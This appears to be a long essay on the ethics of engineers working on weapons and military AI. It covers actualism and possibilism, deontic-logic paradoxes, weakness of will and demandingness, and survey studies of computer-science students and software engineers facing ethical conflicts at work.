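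The answer depends on how much harm her skill adds. Taking the job leads to 10 extra deaths if she gives way, and blocking the feature prevents 50, so she needs a better than one-in-five chance (10/50) of blocking it. If the other programmer were nearly as good as she is, so that 96 people died without her, she would need a chance of more than 4/50, and one in ten would be enough. Engineers who are easy to replace can therefore justify joining even if they are less likely to stand firm, but their managers also have less reason to listen to them.

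The reason her chance is so low also matters. Suppose she would object firmly only one time in five, and her managers would back down half the times she did, which makes one in ten. The managers' reaction is outside her control, so a possibilist has to allow for it. If she takes the job and objects firmly, the expected number of deaths is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 100, or 75, and a possibilist would still tell her to join. But if she were certain to object and the managers backed down only one time in ten, possibilists and actualists would both expect 95 deaths and tell her to refuse. They disagree only about whether to count her own expected weakness. Both would accept "They would never listen to me" as a good reason to refuse, if it is true, but only actualists would accept "I would never dare to say it".

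### Objections to both answers

The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst outcome. The engineer who takes the job because she could block the feature will probably help to kill more people than if she had stayed away. Possibilists would still say she should take it, however high the stakes and however certain she is to give way.

Possibilists reply that a friend should still advise her to refuse. The philosopher Fred Feldman compared this to advising a child who always does the opposite of what adults tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, the adults should tell him to turn left, though he ought to turn right. This explains the friend's advice, but it is awkward when the engineer is advising herself, because she can hardly decide to refuse on the grounds that she ought to accept.

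Actualism has the opposite problem of letting people off too easily. A braver colleague with the same skills might have a duty to take the job and block the feature, while the engineer escapes that duty by being timid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an extreme case in which a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could easily kill nobody, yet an actualist has to say that, of the choices he has today, he ought to kill the one.

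Jackson and Pargetter have a partial answer. They accept that Procrastinate ought to decline and also that he ought to accept and write the review, though he can't do both. A blog post, *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), quotes their explanation of why this is less absurd than it sounds. He ought to decline only because he would not write the review, so if he did accept and write it, he would not have failed in any obligation. Another post, *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), quotes their point that the answer depends on which set of options a person is asking about. If the engineer asks only whether to take the job, the answer is no, but if she asks about the job and the feature together, it is yes. Jackson and Pargetter therefore have to give up the natural principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

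Other philosophers, called securitists, take a middle position. They count a future act as an option only if the person's present intentions and thoughts can ensure that she does it. If the engineer could resolve today to object next month, and the resolution would hold, she can't use her timidity as a reason to refuse. If no resolution would hold, she should plan for her own failure to object as she would for an unreliable colleague's.

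On this view, what she does before accepting the job matters. She could ask for a written right to approve or reject the feature, or tell a colleague that she will resign if it ships. If these steps raised the chance that she would block the feature from 0.1 to 0.3, the expected number of deaths would fall to 85, and taking the job would be better than refusing. Possibilists have less reason to insist on such steps, because she could block the feature without them.

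Actualists, who hold that a person should choose based on what she would actually do later, seem to be right about whether to take a job. The engineer would not put a colleague in charge of safety if he gave way nine times out of ten, and she has no reason to judge herself more leniently. But predicting that she would give way does not make giving way harmless. Those who think, like Forge, that providing the means to kill is wrong will reject the job however likely she is to stand firm.

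### A place at the table

Demis Hassabis, who runs the artificial intelligence laboratory Google DeepMind, once wanted a legal structure that would give the laboratory some independence from Google, its owner, but he did not get it. Mallaby reports in *The Infinity Machine* (2026) that Hassabis came to think that even a governance board would probably fail under real pressure, and that principles written years ahead would probably draw the lines in the wrong places. He decided instead to earn trust inside Google so that he could take part in decisions when safety questions came up. He was talking about AI safety in general, not weapons contracts.

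Alexander Turner, a research scientist who left the laboratory in 2026 after Google signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon, applies the argument to military work and rejects it. The agreement included non-binding wording that the AI should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and it gave Google no veto over lawful uses. Turner asks when a place at the table would produce a binding limit if it could not produce one then. He also thinks Hassabis's doubts about boards apply to individuals. A person at the table faces the same pressure as a board member, often owns shares in the company and has friends there, and can give way without anyone outside the room finding out.

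Turner's reply is essentially actualist, since it judges Hassabis's argument by what insiders did rather than what they can do. One contract is limited evidence, though. Turner admits that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, and the Pentagon was pressing its suppliers for "any lawful use" terms, so perhaps nobody could have got more. Google also dropped out of a Pentagon contest for drone-swarm technology after an internal ethics review, which suggests that insiders sometimes do stop a military project. Still, quiet influence is easy to claim because outsiders can't tell it from no influence. Someone who stays for years to influence military work should be able to name a few decisions that would have gone differently without her.

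Hassabis is right that people may write fixed rules badly, and companies can also change them, as Google did in 2025 when it removed its ban on weapons work. Turner thinks the point of a principle is to commit people in advance, so that they can't talk themselves out of it when the benefits look large. He had proposed a seven-person body to advise on military contracts, as a middle ground between fixed rules and personal trust. Management could overrule it, but the company's AI staff would find out from a yearly report. That would make it easier for a timid reviewer to object and harder for executives to ignore her. The proposal still relied on a chief scientist willing to appoint good reviewers.

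### Leaving and speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who dislike what an organisation does can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it by complaining, which he called voice. The two can work against each other. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though customers could send their goods by lorry. The customers who cared most about good service were the first to switch, so the railways lost their most demanding critics, and public money covered the lost income.

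Something similar can happen in a weapons company if the engineers who worry most about civilian deaths resign first, leaving those who worry least in the meetings. A company with a long government contract may not be hurt by their loss, and its managers may be relieved. Leaving then weakens protest, especially if the engineer cannot say why she went. Joseph Rotblat, for instance, did not tell his colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos in 1944.

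However, objections usually carry more weight when managers believe the person objecting might leave, especially if the company would struggle to replace them. Turner judged that Google could absorb the loss of a hundred ordinary research engineers, but that losing one indispensable person might change its mind. The crop-survey engineer has some of this power because she wrote most of the detection code. But she can threaten to leave only while she is still there, and the threat works only if her managers believe it. If she has given way nine times out of ten, they have probably noticed and may not believe her.

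An engineer's protest is stronger if she leaves after the company has ignored her objections and she can explain her reasons to people whose opinion matters to the company. Leaving may also free her to say things she could not say as an employee. Staying makes more sense if her objections have changed decisions and nobody else on the team would raise them.

Hirschman also described a trap for people who stay to prevent something worse. The more harmful the organisation becomes, the more there is to prevent, so their reason for staying grows stronger just when they should be thinking of leaving. An engineer could use this reasoning to justify staying for every new version of the targeting software. It would help to decide before she starts what would make her leave, and to tell someone who will remind her.

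### What someone who does the work still owes

Suppose the crop-survey engineer ought to refuse the job, but she takes it and gives way on the feature. Although she has already done wrong, she still ought to do the work carefully. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* defines a contrary-to-duty obligation as one about what ought to happen if something wrong is the case. Someone who breaks a promise ought to apologise, and someone who hurts a friend ought to make amends. Without such obligations, morality would give people no guidance after they had done wrong.

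These obligations are surprisingly hard to state in formal logic. Standard deontic logic, a well-known logic of obligation, uses O(p) to mean that it ought to be the case that p. With ¬ for "not" and → for "if ... then", three of its rules are:

- If O(p → q) and O(p), then O(q).
- O(p) and O(¬p) are never both true.
- If p logically entails q, then O(p) entails O(q).

In 1963, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm gave an example that causes trouble for this logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* sets it out in four sentences, with g for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming":

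1. Jones ought to go: O(g).
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them: O(g → t).
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them: ¬g → O(¬t).
4. He doesn't go: ¬g.

All four could easily be true together. But the first two imply O(t), by the first rule, and the last two imply O(¬t). So Jones ought to tell his neighbours and ought not to tell them, which the second rule forbids.

Rewriting the third sentence to match the second, as O(¬g → ¬t), removes the contradiction, but the new sentence already follows from O(g), and so does its opposite, O(¬g → t). The duty to go would then by itself imply opposite conclusions about what ought to happen if Jones stays at home. Rewriting the second sentence as g → O(t) is no better, because that follows from the fact that he does not go.

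The difficulty arises because O(p) in this logic means that p is true in every ideal situation. Jones goes in all of them, so we can't learn from them what he should do if he stays at home. Contrary-to-duty obligations concern second-best situations, which the logic does not rank.

### Gentle murder

The philosopher James Forrester published a sharper version in 1984. Robinson (2010), in *Reply to “Forrester's Paradox”*, restates it as a legal system with two rules: Smith must not murder Jones, and if Smith does murder Jones, he must do it gently. The rules sound sensible enough. Now suppose Smith murders Jones.

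The case has the same form if the engineer makes the targeting software. Let m stand for "she makes the software" and d for "she makes the software and makes it discriminate", meaning that it distinguishes soldiers from civilians. Assume again that she ought not to make it:

1. O(¬m)
2. m → O(d)
3. m

The second and third lines imply O(d). Making discriminating software requires making software, so d entails m, and by the third rule O(d) entails O(m). So a premise about how to do something wrong leads to the conclusion that the engineer ought to make the software, although by the first line she ought not to.

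The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a similar absurdity to the same rule. The rule implies that if Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed, then Smith ought to have been robbed.

Many logicians deal with this by using a conditional obligation, written O(d/m), which means that d ought to be the case given m. It does not entail that m ought to be the case, just as a rule about how to treat prisoners of war does not entail that there ought to be prisoners. José Carmo and Andrew Jones, whose system the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, also distinguish ideal from actual obligations. Ideally the engineer ought to refuse, but once she has settled on doing the work, her actual obligation is to make the weapon discriminate. The encyclopedia objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings and that it is unclear which obligation should guide action. It suggests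 that the obligations are of the same kind but apply at different times.

That works well for a promise to meet a friend on Friday, because by Saturday all you can do is apologize. It works less well for a job, because the engineer can resign on any day of the project. Until the software is finished, she ought to stop, and if she doesn't stop, she ought to be careful. Announcing that she will carry on doesn't remove her obligation to stop, because she is still able to stop.

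### Careful work and permission

Someone could make the same mistake in ordinary language by arguing that engineers have a duty to make weapons as safe and accurate as possible, that they can't do this without making weapons, and that making them must therefore be permissible. But the duty applies only if they make weapons, so it doesn't support the conclusion. Forge could agree that anyone who designs a weapon, wrongly in his view, should at least prevent it from exploding in its user's hands. Someone who thinks weapons work is entirely proper would also agree, so we can't use the duty to decide which of them is right.

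Galliott's argument that good engineers could make weapons less harmful is different, because it concerns the good that taking part would do. It may succeed if the safeguards save enough lives, but then the justification for taking part would be the lives saved, not the duty to be careful.

Careful work reduces the wrong. On Lepora and Goodin's equation, using the invented scores from earlier, the engineer's blame for tuning the software was 0.9 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.45. If her tests and warnings reduced the badness of the wrongful strikes from 1 to 0.6, her blame would be 0.27, which is much lower but still not zero. *Session 2*, a set of course notes from Ruhr University Bochum, makes the general point that people distinguish better and worse ways of violating a duty when they assign blame.

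How to do the work carefully depends on why it is wrong. If the software mistakes farmers for soldiers, the engineer should measure how often this happens, report the figure honestly even if the contractor dislikes it, and give the operator a way to call off a strike. If the war is unjust, accuracy helps less. Better software may spare the farmers while killing more of the soldiers who are rightly defending them, and an army that trusts its software may strike more often. In that case, being careful might mean fixing the errors that endanger civilians and declining to improve anything else.

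Some of these obligations outlast the job. After the engineer leaves, she can no longer refuse to write the code, but if she learns of a fault that makes the software mistake ambulances for trucks, she ought to warn whoever can fix it. The developer who ought to work on air defences but stays in advertising still ought to help in some way, perhaps by training the person who takes the post or giving up a few weekends when the system fails.

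## Whether someone can believe the work is wrong and still do it

The missile engineer has told her friends for six years that the missile she works on is wrong and that she ought to stop. She may not really believe this, or she may believe it but lack the will to leave, think something else matters more, or think nobody could fairly expect her to give up her career. Her friends can't tell which is true just because she stays. Some philosophers think they can say a little more, because they believe that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must have some motive not to do it.

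### Moral belief and motive

In its simplest version, motivational internalism is the view that a person who judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily at least somewhat motivated to do it (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011, *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*). That seems too strong, because someone with severe depression can know that she ought to visit her sick father and feel no motivation to go.

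In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith allowed for people who believe an act is wrong and still do it. *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* (Strandberg, 2024) explains his view that anyone who judges it right to do something is either motivated to do it or "practically irrational". The irrational include people suffering from apathy, depression, addiction or weakness of will.

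Smith also had to explain how a belief could bring a motive with it. Many philosophers agree with David Hume that beliefs move people only in combination with desires. People who believe that a train leaves at noon go to the station only if they want to catch it. Smith answers that the engineer who judges that she ought to stop believes that she would want to stop if she were fully rational, meaning well informed and with desires that fit together. If she believes this and has no wish at all to stop, her attitudes don't fit together. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith, 2024), he still holds that moral judgement and motive have some necessary connection, although he now thinks that his earlier book's route to its theory of value was a dead end.

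His other argument is about people who change their minds. Suppose a designer who thought her missile would deter war becomes convinced that it makes war more likely. If she is good and strong-willed, everyone would expect her to lose some enthusiasm for the project. Internalists can explain this easily. Smith thought their opponents, externalists, could explain it only by saying she has a general desire to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. He called such a motive "a fetish or moral vice", because a good person cares about the people the missile will hit and not just about doing the right thing.

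Externalists think that the connection between judgement and motive is common but not necessary. Their main example is the amoralist, who judges that something is wrong and doesn't care. *The Amoralist Challenge to Internalism* (2005) quotes David Brink's claim that we can imagine someone who regards a demand as truly moral "and yet remains unmoved". Brink adds that if sympathy is a deep and widely shared trait, most people will still want to comply with morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), the philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir answers the charge of fetishism by pointing out that a good person can want to be moral and also care directly about other people.

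Svavarsdóttir's example of an amoralist is Patrick, who is good at moral reasoning but shows no sign of acting on it. Internalists have to say that he has a motive too faint to notice, or that he doesn't really accept the judgements he utters. In *Author Replies to Critics* (Svavarsdóttir, 2001), she argues that they need a reason other than internalism itself to dismiss the obvious alternative, that he accepts the judgements and doesn't care.

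This is a good objection to the simple version, but Smith can agree that Patrick is unmoved and call him irrational. Wallace (2001), commenting on Svavarsdóttir's argument, distinguishes two ways of being like Patrick. One man thinks his obligations give him reasons to act but still isn't moved, perhaps because he is depressed, so he is irrational by his own standards. Another accepts that he has obligations but denies that they give him any reason to act. He may be badly mistaken, but his attitudes are hard to call inconsistent. Wallace's distinction seems to fit more people than either internalism or externalism alone.

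Empirical evidence has not settled the dispute. Björklund and colleagues describe a study by Shaun Nichols in which most laypeople said that psychopaths can understand moral requirements without being motivated to comply. Adina Roskies cited patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex who seem to reason normally about morality without being moved by it. Her critics doubt both that these patients have real moral beliefs and that they lack moral motives.

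### What each side expects of the missile engineer

Neither internalists nor externalists predict that the engineer will resign. Internalists claim only that she has some motive to leave, and a good salary can outweigh it. So her six years on the project are no evidence against either side.

Internalists and externalists disagree about an engineer who says her work on a missile is wrong but feels no inclination to leave it. If her company offered her a move to its weather-satellite division, with the same pay, the same colleagues and equally interesting work, internalists would expect her to be at least a little inclined to accept. If she weren't, they would conclude that she didn't mean what she said about the missile, or that something like depression was interfering. Externalists would also expect most engineers to want the move, because most people have some sympathy for the victims,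 but they can accept that she sincerely believes the work is wrong and doesn't care.

Some internalists would make an exception if she used to care. Björklund and colleagues call this view deferred internalism. A woman who worried about the missile for years and then went numb has lost her motive without changing her mind, so it still makes sense to say she believes the work is wrong. It is harder to say this of someone who has never been moved by a moral judgement.

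The dispute matters to a colleague who wants to persuade her to leave. If Smith is right, convincing her that the work is wrong will give her some motive to stop, provided she is rational. If the externalists are right, the colleague may convince her and still have to make her care, perhaps by introducing her to people who have lived through a missile attack. But her duty, like that of Hart's swindler, doesn't depend on what motivates her.

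### Acting against one's better judgement

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare held a much stronger view than Smith's. He thought that an engineer who is able to leave but stays doesn't believe she ought to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out his reasoning. Moral judgements guide conduct, so they must answer the question "What shall I do?" Only a command to oneself, such as "Let me leave", can answer it, and people who sincerely accept such a command obey it if they can. On this view, an engineer who calls her work wrong but stays is either psychologically unable to leave or means only that other people call it wrong.

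R. M. Hare argued that people who act against a moral judgment they profess either can't do otherwise or don't mean the judgment in its full sense. Some people do call weapons work wrong only to echo friends who dislike the arms industry, but Hare's two explanations don't cover everybody. The philosopher J. L. Austin described taking two portions of an ice cream dessert that had one for each guest, and pointed out that people often give in to temptation calmly, "and even with finesse". An engineer who renews her security pass and books her summer holiday around the test schedule isn't acting under an irresistible compulsion.

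Donald Davidson was certain that people sometimes act against their better judgement, but he saw why philosophers deny it. *A Critique of Davidson on Weakness of the Will* sets out his puzzle as three claims that seem inconsistent. Applied to the engineer, they are:

1. If she wants to leave more than she wants to stay, and believes she is free to do either, she will leave if she does either intentionally.
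2. If she judges that it would be better to leave than to stay, she wants to leave more than she wants to stay.
3. People sometimes intentionally do what they judge to be worse.

The first two claims imply that an engineer who judges it better to leave, and believes she is free to, will never intentionally stay. Davidson kept all three by distinguishing the conditional judgement that leaving is better given everything she has considered from the unconditional judgement that leaving is better. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he held that an unconditional judgement amounts to an intention, and that a rational person bases it on everything she has considered, while a weak-willed person bases it on only some of those things. Suppose the engineer has thought about the victims, her pay and her friends on the team, and concluded that together they favour leaving. When the renewal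 form arrives, she judges from the pay and the friends alone that staying is better, and signs.

Davidson's solution describes a common kind of failure, but it oddly implies that the engineer who stays has judged, in the sense that governs what she does, that staying is better. His account does not allow for someone who says "I should leave, and that's final", means it unconditionally, and stays. To allow for her, we would probably have to give up the second claim and accept that people do not always most want to do what they judge best.

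Richard Holton thinks that weakness of will is mainly a failure to keep resolutions. According to a review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he defines it as unreasonably revising a resolution in response to the very temptations it was meant to defeat. Suppose the engineer makes a resolution in January to quit in June, expecting that the June bonus will tempt her to stay. When June comes, she looks at the bonus and decides that another year would be sensible. By then she may really believe that staying is best, so she isn't acting against her judgement. But she is still weak-willed in Holton's sense, because she gave up her resolution in response to the bonus it was meant to withstand.

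Changing her mind would not be weak if she had learned something relevant, such as that the government had cancelled the missile and her team would be dismantling the stockpile. If she had always thought she should leave but never resolved to, Holton would not call her weak-willed, though Davidson would. *What in the world is weakness of will?* argues that Holton was right to distinguish breaking a resolution from acting against one's own judgment, but went too far in claiming that ordinary people use the term only for broken resolutions. Engineers can fail in either way. Setting a date and telling a friend may help an engineer who breaks resolutions, but does nothing for one who never makes any.

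### Four reasons to stay

An engineer who says her weapons work is wrong but keeps doing it may be insincere, merely repeating what her friends think. Her will may be weak, in Davidson's sense or Holton's. She may think that her duty to stop is real but that something outweighs it, such as her country's need for the missile or her children's need for her income. Her staying is then not puzzling, because she thinks the work is wrong in one respect but right overall, just as people choose a dessert they know is bad for their health. Or she may think that leaving would be better but that it is a greater sacrifice than anyone can demand of her.

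All four could lead to the same six years on the project. They should lead to different behaviour if her circumstances change.

| Why she stays | If she gets an equally good civilian job offer | What she thinks of a colleague in her position who also stays |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't really believe the work is wrong | She treats it like any other offer | She sees nothing to criticise |
| Her will is weak | She accepts with relief, or means to accept and lets the deadline pass | She thinks he is failing as she is |
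| She thinks something outweighs the duty | She accepts if the reason was income, and declines if it was national defence | She thinks he is right to stay |
| She thinks leaving is too much to demand | She accepts | She doesn't blame him, but would if he could leave easily |

An engineer's past is also evidence of why she stays. Drafts of resignation letters and a series of missed dates for leaving suggest a weak will. If she said in her second year that she couldn't leave until she had paid off her student loans, and in her fourth that she couldn't leave until she had paid off her car, the cost of leaving is probably not what keeps her there. If she stays because she thinks the country needs the missile, she should be able to say what would change her mind, such as its sale to an aggressive government.

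Asking the engineer why she stays is less reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral motivation calls people's reports of their own motives notoriously unreliable, and an engineer with a weak will has an interest in saying that she would lose too much by leaving. She may even come to believe it, and after a few years of excuses no longer think the work is wrong. Some people also have more than one of these reasons. These tests don't show what engineers have actually said and done.

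The same tests apply to a developer who says she ought to be helping with air defences but stays in advertising. If the defence ministry matched her salary and she still didn't apply, pay was not what was stopping her.

### How much a duty can cost

An engineer who says nobody could fairly ask her to leave is raising what philosophers call a demandingness objection. They usually raise it against utilitarianism, which can require people to give most of what they have to those who need it more.

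Her claim that the duty is real but requires too great a sacrifice to be demanded of her could justify her work, if the sacrifice cancels the duty, or only excuse it. If the claim is only an excuse, she ought to look for a way to leave the work and avoid making the missile more harmful in the meantime.

If the missile engineer quits, she bears the loss, but if she keeps her job, the people her missile wrongly kills lose their lives, and they could also complain that this is too much to ask. That complaint is stronger against a duty to help than against a duty not to harm. A man may refuse to give his savings to a stranger, but he may not rob the stranger to protect his savings. So a large pay cut could cancel the advertising developer's duty to help with air defences in peacetime, but it would do much less to cancel the missile engineer's duty to stop.

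*Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (2015) goes further and calls the sacrifices that a moral theory requires "a red herring". It argues that if utilitarianism is too demanding, that is because it holds people responsible for too much. The engineer could fairly object to a duty to prevent every wrongful strike by her country's army, because it would make her responsible for the decisions of thousands of other people. A duty not to design the missile makes her responsible only for her own work. On this account, the duty to refuse isn't too demanding, however much she sacrifices by refusing.

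The cost of refusing seems to matter even when the duty concerns only what a person does herself. If refusing meant ten years in a labour camp, most people would think that cost was relevant. *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition* (2018) argues that the morality of respect and the morality of cooperation raise their own problems of demandingness, separate from those raised by concern for other people's welfare. A duty merely to keep out of something can also be very demanding.

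Whether losing a career justifies staying depends on how much harm the work is expected to contribute to. Someone who fixes bugs in mapping software that an army also uses may have only a small chance of contributing to a wrongful death. It would be unreasonable to expect her to give up her livelihood over that, so she is justified in staying. But the crop-survey engineer in the earlier example could expect her refusal to prevent 14.5 unjust deaths, which no salary outweighs. If the work contributes directly to killings that are probably wrong, losing a career can at most excuse a person for staying.

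What an engineer would lose by leaving weapons work also depends on her easiest way out, which is rarely a dramatic resignation. She may be able to ask for a transfer, turn down one task, or find another job before giving notice. If she could move to weather satellites at a slightly lower salary, she can't justify staying on missiles by pointing to the hardship of unemployment.

Hardship excuses less if people create it themselves. If the engineer decided that the missile was wrong and then took out a large mortgage that only a missile engineer's bonus could cover, she has a weaker excuse than if she had bought the house first or needed the money for her son's medical care. Disappointing a manager is a real difficulty, but a small one, and it excuses very little.

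### Savings and visas

Suppose two people on a missile team both think the work is wrong. One is a 57-year-old senior guidance engineer who has paid off his house and could live on his savings for years. The other is 26, in her second year with the company, and sends part of her salary to her parents. Her work visa depends on her job, so if she is dismissed, she may have to leave the country before she can find another employer.

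The missile does the same harm whichever of them works on it, but she would lose far more by refusing. He would lose income, status and the daily company of people he likes, which may feel terrible without leaving him badly off. He also has less reason to call his contribution small if he designed the guidance system and she tests parts of it. In Lepora and Goodin's equation, he might score 0.9 for responsibility and 0.5 for contribution. She might score 0.5 for responsibility, because she fears losing her visa, and 0.1 for contribution. If the badness of the wrongful strikes is set at 1 and neither shares the army's purposes, his blame is 0.45 and hers is 0.05. The scores are invented, but his blame is greater both because he is more responsible and because he contributes more.

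If her testing makes a real difference to wrongful strikes, her visa probably excuses her work but doesn't justify it. The excuse is limited, because while she has the job she can apply to other employers, ask to work on something else, and decline to volunteer for extra work on the missile. It no longer applies once she can stay in the country without the company's support. It was never very strong if she accepted the job knowing what it was and had a similar offer from a company that makes hospital scanners.

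Age and rank are only rough guides to how much someone can risk by refusing. A senior engineer may have a wife whose treatment depends on his company's health insurance, and a junior one may have rich parents. Legal protection against dismissal, where it exists, can also make refusing less risky.

A manager who gave the worst tasks to people on visas because they couldn't easily refuse would be more to blame than the people who did them. The senior engineer could offer to speak for his junior colleague, since he risks less by objecting. If the missile were needed to stop an invasion, and the duty were to join the project instead of leaving it, his savings would still make it easier for him to act, because he could afford to take a badly paid post in the army's laboratory. A junior engineer whose visa tied her to a civilian employer might not be free to follow him.

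## What engineers and scientists say and do when work conflicts with their views

Researchers have mostly studied the gap between engineers' moral views and their work by asking engineers about it. People tend to describe their own conduct favorably, and an engineer who seems to act against her views may hold more complicated views than the researcher's questions capture.

### Students looking for their first job

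Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. They told participants the survey would help teachers understand how students look for jobs, and asked harmless questions first, so that people would be less likely to adjust their answers to look good.

Students ranked what mattered to them in a job, ticked the companies they had applied to, and then said how they felt about five uses of their labour: for military purposes, by a company that exploits workers, and in ways that harm the environment, other people's privacy or their mental health. If they were concerned about military use and had applied to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon or Microsoft, the survey showed them a list of that company's military work. They then had to say whether they had known about it and whether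 it changed their opinion of applying.

The students ranked pay first among six listed considerations, with a mean rank of 2.31, followed by professional development, work-life balance, location and workplace culture. Ethical concerns came last, at 5.01. About 65% of the students had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

The low rank is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks. A student who would never work on weapons might still rank pay first, because hardly any of the jobs she is considering involve weapons, while their pay varies. A ranking shows how people choose between acceptable jobs, but not which jobs they would refuse.

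Of the 80 final-year students and recent graduates who answered the question about military use, nearly half had no concern. The rest chose between three statements, which differed in what the respondent would avoid.

| Concern about military use | Where the student would still apply | Share of the 80 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anywhere | 47.5% |
| Slight | Teams that do not directly supply the military | 22.5% |
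| Moderate | Teams that do not supply it even indirectly | 17.5% |
| Strong | Only companies with no military contracts | 12.5% |

Men were about twice as likely as other students to have no concern (58% against 30%).

Abdalla and colleagues also conclude that students underestimate how much their peers care. By their reading, 30% of students had a moderate or strong concern, but the students guessed that only 17% of their field did. The wording of the question makes this doubtful, because students had to pick the statement that best described the views of *most* job-seeking graduates. The 17% is the share of students who picked one of the two more worried statements. Since 70% of the students had a slight concern at most, even a student who knew the exact figures should have said that most graduates were not very worried.

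### How many students contradicted themselves

Only the ten students of the 80 who had a strong concern said they would avoid a company altogether. A student with a slight concern who applied to work on Google's maps was doing what she had said she would do, but the software still counted her application as a possible conflict.

Other students had not known about the contracts. This was true of six people, though only 12 answered the question. Those six can't have been ignoring their own judgement about contracts they had never heard of, although they could have found them with a quick search.

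Across all five issues, 55% of those who had a concern and had applied to a company involved said explicitly that they were now less likely to apply there. The survey ended at that point, so it is unclear how many of them withdrew an application or turned down an offer. Some of the others may have been postponing the decision. One student wrote that a company's cloud services for the military would not stop them from applying but would be a factor in whether they accepted a job.

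Among students who said the information would not change their decision, about a fifth said salary and prestige outweighed their concerns. Another fifth wanted to find out more or think about what their own role would be, and a similar number said no large company could avoid such things, or made some other moral argument. Students who worried about military use often said their decision would depend on the team. Others put the responsibility on managers or lawmakers, or said the company would just hire somebody else. Canadians wrote more often about desperation, and one said they would take "internships from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless. Americans wrote more about pay and careers.

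These explanations resemble the reasons the missile engineer might have for staying. The student who feared homelessness thought that refusing was too much to ask. Another wrote that more money meant "further compromised morals. Unfortunately", which suggests that this student expected to act against their own judgement. But some students wrote that military work would be an honour or would feel patriotic. Forge would say they are wrong about their duty, but their applications are consistent with their views.

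The sample was small, and most of the main results come from about 90 final-year students and recent graduates. Participants volunteered after seeing an email or a Reddit post. Abdalla and colleagues note that people who answer surveys without payment are often more socially engaged than others, so students in general may care less about these issues than this group did. The figures are a reasonable guide to the kinds of reasons students give, but not to how common each one is.

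The survey also can't show that ethics teaching fails, because nearly all the students came from universities that taught some ethics, which left no untaught group for comparison. The teaching may also have left out military uses of technology. Fiesler, Garrett and Beard found no syllabus that covered them in their 2020 review of technology ethics courses, which Abdalla and colleagues cite.

### Engineers who acted on their concerns

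Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers to describe ethical concerns they had had about a system someone wanted them to work on, and what they had done about them. The researchers received 115 replies and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Military use was the most common concern, raised by 17 people, ahead of privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Five of the 17 were worried about navigation software for autonomous drones.

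Widder and colleagues looked for people who already had concerns, so they could not estimate how many engineers have such concerns or act on them. But their respondents averaged 17 years of programming experience and could describe what they had done, whereas most of the students had only applied for jobs.

The engineers responded differently depending on what they objected to. One reported a fault in a simulation of construction cranes, and the company welcomed the report and traced the fault to a data entry error. The same engineer objected to a feature that rounded the coordinates of houses, which would have wrongly denied some people flood insurance. He proposed a third answer, "maybe", for houses near the boundary of a flood zone. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

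An engineer who objects to a company's whole purpose has no fix to propose. One engineer at a payday lender said that raising his concern would have amounted to asking the founders to shut the company down. People who objected to military work were often in the same position, so their main choice was whether to do it.

Some engineers and scientists asked for another project, which was easier for senior people at firms with plenty of other work. One respondent's company had a policy of not requiring anyone to work on military software. Others turned down job offers, which many found easier than resigning. An engineer who had become a Buddhist decided that weapons work was wrong. He began asking job interviewers what their companies' products were for, and thought he might have to move to avoid defence contracts. Another, who built war simulations, wanted to leave the industry but found that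 this experience appealed mainly to other defence companies.

A few engineers refused in secret. One pretended to complete a task, and another deliberately built a poor system for getting past spam filters. Sabotage like this may be harmless with spam, but it would be dangerous with targeting software, because an army might use the faulty system.

Engineers who left often saw the company replace them. One who had turned down a contract later thought it would have been better to accept it and do a bad job, which is close to the older chemist's advice to George. But one engineer thought his departure had probably doomed a project because nobody else on it could do the work, and another heard that his client had cancelled the project after he resigned. The last two cases fit the point that rare skills and delay can make a refusal effective, though the doomed project was only the engineer's guess.

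Money and visas affected what people felt able to do. One interviewee could afford to act because his father had died and left him life insurance money. Another said that Indian engineers on American work visas take whatever jobs they can get, because if they lose one they have to find another quickly or leave the country. Some respondents found it hard to confront a boss they liked, and one said that working remotely helped because he cared less about his manager's opinion. The engineer who resigned over the insurance feature was once so distressed by what an employer wanted that he vomited in the car park before work. These people were all describing their own past conduct, so they may have exaggerated the pressure they were under, but they probably didn't invent it.

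A larger survey suggests that most developers would go along with a troubling request. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), over half of 421 developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Almost three-quarters said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security tool that watches citizens. Some may think such tools are justified, and the request was hypothetical.

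People often expect to make better moral choices than they do. Kristina Diekmann, a professor of management, says in an article quoted by Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business that people predict their behaviour by thinking about what they should do, but often choose by thinking about what they want. If she is right, some of the developers who said they would refuse to build the feature would probably build it too.

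### Ethics professors

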